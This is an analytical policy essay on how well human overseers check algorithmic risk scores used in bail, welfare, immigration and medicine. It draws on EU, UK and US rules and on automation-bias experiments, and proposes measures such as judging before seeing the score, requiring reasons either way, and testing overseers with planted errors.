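| Competence and training | Yes, after a suitable course |
| Authority | Doubtful, because a supervisor has to sign |
| Necessary support | Doubtful, if clerks have no time to write the reasons |

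In the threshold model, suppose that *F* = 1, *D* = 3 and *k* = 0.6. A clerk who cares only about these downsides will override a score only if at least 90 percent sure that it is wrong (3.6/4). If training on automation bias raises the clerk's estimate of the chance that one score is wrong from 60 to 80 percent, the training has worked as intended, but the clerk will still accept the score because 80 percent is below the threshold.

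A court could interpret the articles more strictly and find that a clerk who needs a supervisor's signature lacks authority, or that people can't effectively oversee a system if overriding it damages their careers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof similarly did not treat a formal division of roles as decisive. But it is unclear who would be in breach. Article 14 applies to the software's maker, who does not write the appraisal rules. Article 26 applies to the job centre, but leaves it free to organise its own resources, and in this example the job centre is following national law.

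A national rule that prevents officials from overriding a score is easier to challenge than one that discourages them from doing so. Spanish officers can raise but not lower a risk level that VioGén computes. If VioGén is an AI system under the Act, that restriction seems to conflict with the Act's requirement that people be able to disregard or reverse an output. Spain could answer that a one-way rule is appropriate and proportionate because underestimating the risk may lead to a woman's death.

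### Tests in the UK and the United States

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with a test under which a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, so the influence of the score matters, as it did in the SCHUFA ruling. The Act treats solely automated decisions more leniently than EU law does. It restricts those that use sensitive data, but otherwise generally allows significant automated decisions if the person receives information about them, can comment, can obtain human intervention and can contest the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

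California's privacy regulator has written a more concrete test. Under its rules on automated decision technology, a human is involved only if that person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A Polish clerk hurrying through interviews would have struggled to meet this test, because authority is not enough without the analysis. But California's rules apply to businesses, not to courts, police or job centres. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

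The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI act applied to AI that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A company could not avoid the act simply by having a person make the final choice. People could appeal against an adverse decision and, where technically feasible, have a human review it.

US federal guidance has a similar starting point. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, train the people who operate them, ensure human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum could apply to the immigration detention tool, if that tool counts as AI, but it does not govern the state courts and county offices that use many of the American scores.

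The rules differ in whether they regulate the tool, the overseer's powers or the overseer's incentives.

| Rule | The tool | The overseer's powers | The overseer's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Sound methods and error control, if a law authorises the decision | Human intervention | Indirectly, through challenges |
| AI Act Article 14 | Design that allows oversight | Ability to override | Not directly |
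| AI Act Article 26 | Use according to the maker's instructions | Competence, training and authority | Possibly, if support includes enough time |
| UK 2025 Act | Limits on the use of sensitive data | Meaningful involvement | Indirectly, through challenges |
| California's involvement test | Not covered | Authority to change the decision | Not covered, though the person must do the analysis |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as first passed | Protection against discrimination | Human review on appeal | Indirectly, through appeals |
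| US federal memorandum | Testing before use | Oversight and training | Indirectly, through appeals |

No rule in the table expressly limits the consequences an overseer may face for overriding a score. A right to challenge the decision changes incentives the most, because it makes wrongly following a score more likely to come to light and so raises *F*. This works only if the affected person knows that a score played a part and the overseer learns the result of the challenge. The challenge also needs a record to review, and Poland's interviews were not recorded.

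## Changes to the duty that may keep overseers independent

A right to challenge a decision helps only after the overseer has made it. Legislatures and agencies can also change the duty itself, including when overseers see the score, what they must write down, and what happens to them if they disagree with it. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from experiments in which participants had no legal duty to consult the AI's advice, so it applies only loosely to scores that overseers must consult by law.

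### Recording a judgment before the score appears

An overseer who must record a provisional decision before seeing the score can't use the score as a starting point. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each read X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible abnormalities were present, with help from a set of neural networks. Some saw the AI's results alongside the X-ray. The others recorded a diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the results.

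Judging first made the radiologists more independent. When the AI flagged an abnormality, they reported it 65 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for radiologists who saw the flag from the start. But they resisted good advice as well as bad. Their accuracy on the abnormalities about which experts seldom disagree was as follows.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's results from the start | 96% | 62% |
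| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first cost 2 points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 4 when it was wrong. If *e* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, judging first raises overall accuracy only when

4*e* > 2(1 − *e*), which rearranges to *e* > 1/3.

This AI was wrong about 6 percent of the time across all the abnormalities. The one-third threshold is very rough, because the sample was small and the 4-point gain could be due to chance. Still, a delay is more likely to help with warnings that are mostly false alarms, as high overdose scores may be, than with advice that is nearly always right.

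The radiologists who judged first also made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to about 5 percent of their disagreements with it. When they saw an abnormality that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent in the other group. A judge or clerk who commits to a decision first might open the score only because the law requires it.

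Doctors in a later trial were more willing to change their minds. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors complex cases and a customized version of the language model GPT-4. The doctors scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when they judged first and then consulted the AI, and 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

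Doctors who judged first improved their answers on those decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. They may have used the advice partly because the AI wrote a comparison of the two opinions that spelled out their disagreements. But the AI received the doctor's answer along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that its supposedly independent analysis drew on that answer. A checklist has the same problem if the overseer fills it in, because a Spanish officer who has just written "low risk" may mark the indicators to match.

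Whether or not it improves accuracy, recording a first judgment makes it possible to measure how much people rely on the score. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard laboratory design, in which a person makes a prediction, receives advice and then decides, and researchers measure reliance by comparing the two answers. An agency that kept both answers could show a court how much its decisions depend on the score, which matters under the SCHUFA ruling. The comparison would be worthless if busy staff entered arbitrary first answers to reach the next screen.

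Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested less demanding prompts in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 online participants to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately, these prompts reduced but did not eliminate the tendency to accept wrong suggestions. Participants gave the worst ratings to the prompts that reduced it most. If an agency lets staff choose the software they find most pleasant, they may therefore choose software that does the least to stop them accepting wrong suggestions. The prompts helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

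A second opinion has a similar trade-off. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found in three experiments that people who always saw a second opinion accepted less bad AI advice but rejected more good advice. People who could choose when to ask a peer sometimes accepted less bad advice without rejecting more good advice. This mildly supports Austria's plan to give job centre advisers a colleague they could ask about doubtful scores.

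### Asking for reasons either way

Overseers who must explain only their disagreements have less work to do if they agree. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool, which recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action, reportedly works this way. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

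Privacy International campaigns against the tool, but its account is based on documents that the Home Office released after a year of freedom of information requests. A statement on behalf of affected clients, which Privacy International published with a later complaint, adds that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

A decision by the ICO, the UK's information regulator, records the Home Office's defence of IPIC. The Home Office says that IPIC is not machine learning, because it applies business rules that include or exclude cases and is "not trained". It also says that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and that it sets no targets for either. This defence does not contradict the report about explanations, because officials without targets can still find one answer quicker than the other. However, Privacy International gives no acceptance rate, so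 the effect on decisions is unknown.

In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO that human review was inadequate and that some decisions might be solely automated. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* reports no outcome. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC in October 2026 among the tools the Home Office is trialling or using.

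The threshold model needs one more term to describe a duty to explain both answers. If *h* is the effort of following a score, the overseer overrides when

*q* > (*D* + *k* − *h*)/(*F* + *D*).

With equal blame (*F* = *D* = 1), requiring an explanation only for overrides, with a burden of 0.4, raises the threshold to 0.7. Requiring the same explanation for following the score makes *h* 0.4 as well and returns the threshold to 0.5.

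Requiring officials to explain acceptances as well as rejections would take much more of their time. If they receive 10,000 recommendations a year, accept 95 percent of them and spend two minutes on each explanation, explaining the rejections takes about 17 hours, and explaining the acceptances would take another 317. Staff under pressure would soon paste in the same sentence every time. Requiring reasons for a random tenth of all decisions would take less time. The cases should be selected only after the official has decided, so that neither accepting nor rejecting looks like less work.

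What overseers have to justify also matters. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) studied people doing a simulated flight task with an automated aid. It counted how often they missed a problem that the aid failed to report, and how often they followed a wrong instruction from the aid despite having better information. Participants made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

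Accountability did not work as well with professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly computerized aircraft, making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots might be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

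When a form includes the question "Why did you depart from the recommendation?", officials have to justify disagreeing. The question "Which facts about this person support your decision?" is closer to accountability for accuracy, and officials can answer it whichever way they decide. An experiment could easily compare forms with each question.

### Showing a score without a recommendation

Removing the recommendation or default leaves the overseer with the same information but less pressure to act on it in a particular way. That pressure can be strong. In the X-ray experiment, the AI displayed its confidence in each abnormality as a percentage and added a red triangle at 60 or above. Radiologists who saw the results from the start reported 20 percent of abnormalities scored 55 to 59, but 48 percent of those scored 60 to 65.

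Part of the rise is reasonable, because a higher percentage is some evidence of the abnormality. After allowing for this, Fogliato and colleagues attributed 24 percentage points to the triangle itself. Among radiologists who had judged first, the triangle's effect was 11 points. The triangle gave no information beyond the percentage beside it, yet it changed many diagnoses, much as Kentucky's recommendation changed bail decisions.

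But a recommendation can correct a bias the overseer already has. Kentucky's recommendation made judges a little less inclined to require money bail from low-risk defendants, and Allegheny's default narrowed the racial gap in investigations at the highest scores. Without a recommendation, a legislature would lose its main way of telling officials how much risk to accept, and agencies would find oversight harder to monitor because there would be no overrides to count.

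Removing the recommendation suits decisions like those of the Colorado child welfare teams, who had time and their own information, and did well with a score that did not trigger any action. It suits bail decisions less well because judges already have a strong reason to prefer one kind of mistake. An agency that removes the recommendation should probably also replace labels such as "high risk" with a statement of how often people with that score have the predicted outcome.

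### Protecting reasoned overrides

A statute could protect overseers from discipline and damages for overriding a score if they recorded their reason before anyone knew the outcome. The reason would have to identify something specific, such as a wrong entry or a fact the score does not count. The protection would not cover overseers who never opened the file or who lied about what was in it.

This lowers *D* in the threshold model. The threshold was 80 percent in the opening section's example of heavy blame for overrides. It falls to 70 percent if the statute cuts *D* from 3 to 1 and writing the reason raises *k* from 0.2 to 0.4.

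The case for such a statute is mostly theoretical. The closest evidence is the mock jury study of radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's result. It suggests that a record of independent judgment already gives doctors some protection. A statute would benefit clerks and doctors most. It would add little for American judges, who already have immunity, and it could not protect anyone from voters or newspapers.

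It would also protect bad overrides, since almost anyone can write a plausible reason for one. If most of the extra overrides were wrong, errors would rise, and a patient injured by one might be unable to sue.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by moving liability to the employer instead of abolishing it. The hospital or agency would compensate the injured person, and the overseer would not be punished for a single reasoned decision. The employer would have a motive to find out whose overrides usually go wrong, and could retrain or reassign those people. But it would also need to be liable for mistakes made by following the score. If only overrides exposed it to claims, it would pressure its staff to agree with the score.

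### Testing overseers with known errors

A training certificate does not show that an overseer would recognize a wrong score. Airport security tests screeners more directly, with software that inserts images of weapons into luggage X-rays and records whether the screener notices. Allegheny's display fault was an accidental test of the same kind, and a child welfare agency could run one deliberately. It could take a closed case, delete three earlier referrals from the inputs, recalculate the score and put the file in a screener's queue. The tester would know that the score is wrong without waiting to see what happens to a family.

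Planting a wrong score in a live case could send somebody to jail or leave a child unprotected, so agencies would have to use old files or stop the decision before it took effect. Old files are hard to pass off as live cases when the overseer interviews the person, as Polish clerks did and Spanish officers do. Testing those overseers would require actors or a separate exercise, and people may be more careful when they know they are in an exercise.

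Each test also needs unaltered cases, because an overseer who suspects a trick can catch every planted error by rejecting every score. Even with those cases, one person's results are too imprecise to use for ranking staff. Someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. If an office of 30 people catches 360 of 600, the margin is about 4 points, or somewhat more if the staff differ a lot in skill. Managers could reasonably use the office's figure to decide whether oversight works.

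Planted errors show whether overseers notice bad data, but not whether they can improve on a score that used the right data. Testing the latter requires some agreement about the right answer. Fogliato and colleagues used the majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists as the right answer, but the radiologists agreed only weakly with one another on the study's deliberately difficult X-rays.

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that it should require tests of human oversight. Article 26 of the Act instead requires competence and training, which an employer can document without testing anyone.

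### Measuring accuracy when some outcomes are missing

Agencies should publish how often overrides are right as well as how many there are, but they can observe only some of the outcomes. In bail cases, they can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

Differences between judges can fill part of the gap. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants whom the tool recommends for release. The strict judge releases 70, and 7 of them get into trouble. The lenient judge releases 90, and 13 get into trouble. If the lenient judge releases everybody the strict one would have released, then of every 100 defendants, both judges would release 70, only the lenient judge would release 20, and neither would release 10. Of the 20 released only by the lenient judge, 6 get into trouble.

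| Defendants | Number | Would get into trouble if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges would release them | 70 | 7 |
| Only the lenient judge would | 20 | 6 |
| Neither would | 10 | Unknown, from 0 to 10 |

The strict judge overrode the tool in the last two groups, a total of 30 cases. Between 6 and 16 of those defendants would have got into trouble, so between 20 and 53 percent of the overrides were right. A court can honestly publish that range but not a single figure. The study of judges in a mid-Atlantic city used a more elaborate version of this reasoning.

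The method requires a rota like that city's, and it fails if the lenient judge would have detained some of the people the strict judge released. A court could narrow the range by sending a random sample of detention overrides to a second judge, who would see neither the score nor the first decision and could order release. This would require another hearing, but some defendants who would otherwise stay in jail would be released. In child welfare, hospital records can provide outcomes for both investigated and uninvestigated families.

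### When more independence makes decisions worse

All these changes help only if the overseer has something useful to add. Most of the mid-Atlantic city's judges did worse than the algorithm, so encouraging them to override it more could lead to more mistakes. The veterinary radiologists were also less accurate than the AI alone (90 to 91 percent against 94 percent), whichever order they worked in.

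The largest recent experiment with professionals found that they relied too little on good advice and were influenced too much by biased advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they picked had done well.

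About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" machine learning model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models equally, but neither closely. Even when a model strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The advice still changed whom they favoured. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model, and on average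 those with advice earned no more than those without.

These overseers were independent if measured by how often they overrode the models, but their independence neither made them money nor kept the generic model's bias out of their decisions. The experiment put them at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers gave the models only facts that the participants could also see, so the participants had no extra information with which to improve on the advice. The models had also learned from the same pool of applicants, so following their advice may look better than it would with new applicants.

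In follow-up interviews for EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted guidance on when to override the score. The paper therefore recommends giving decision-makers clear guidelines on overriding, along with data about their own performance. Both could help people disagree with a score more selectively, which matters more than disagreeing more often.

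Narrowing overseers' discretion is one way to make their overrides more selective. Suppose overseers make 100 overrides. Forty rest on a fact not included in the score, and 28 of those are right. The other 60 rest on a general impression of the person, and only 21 of those are right. Together, the overrides correct 49 errors and add 51, so a binding score would do slightly better. If the rules allow only the 40 overrides based on missing facts, overseers correct 28 errors and add 12, which is better than either full discretion or none.

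Overseers could evade such a rule by presenting an impression as a new fact, much as some Polish clerks chose answers to get the profile they wanted. Requiring a document or other checkable source would make this harder, but would also block some good overrides based on what a person said in an interview.

A binding rule is easier to enforce and treats people with the same score alike. It makes most sense where the score predicts the outcome that the decision legally depends on and where, in tests, staff rarely improve on the score. It makes less sense in sentencing, where judges can pursue other legitimate goals. Even when a score is binding, somebody needs the power to correct its inputs. If Allegheny's score had been binding and nobody could correct the record, the software fault there would have closed some of the cases that screeners investigated.
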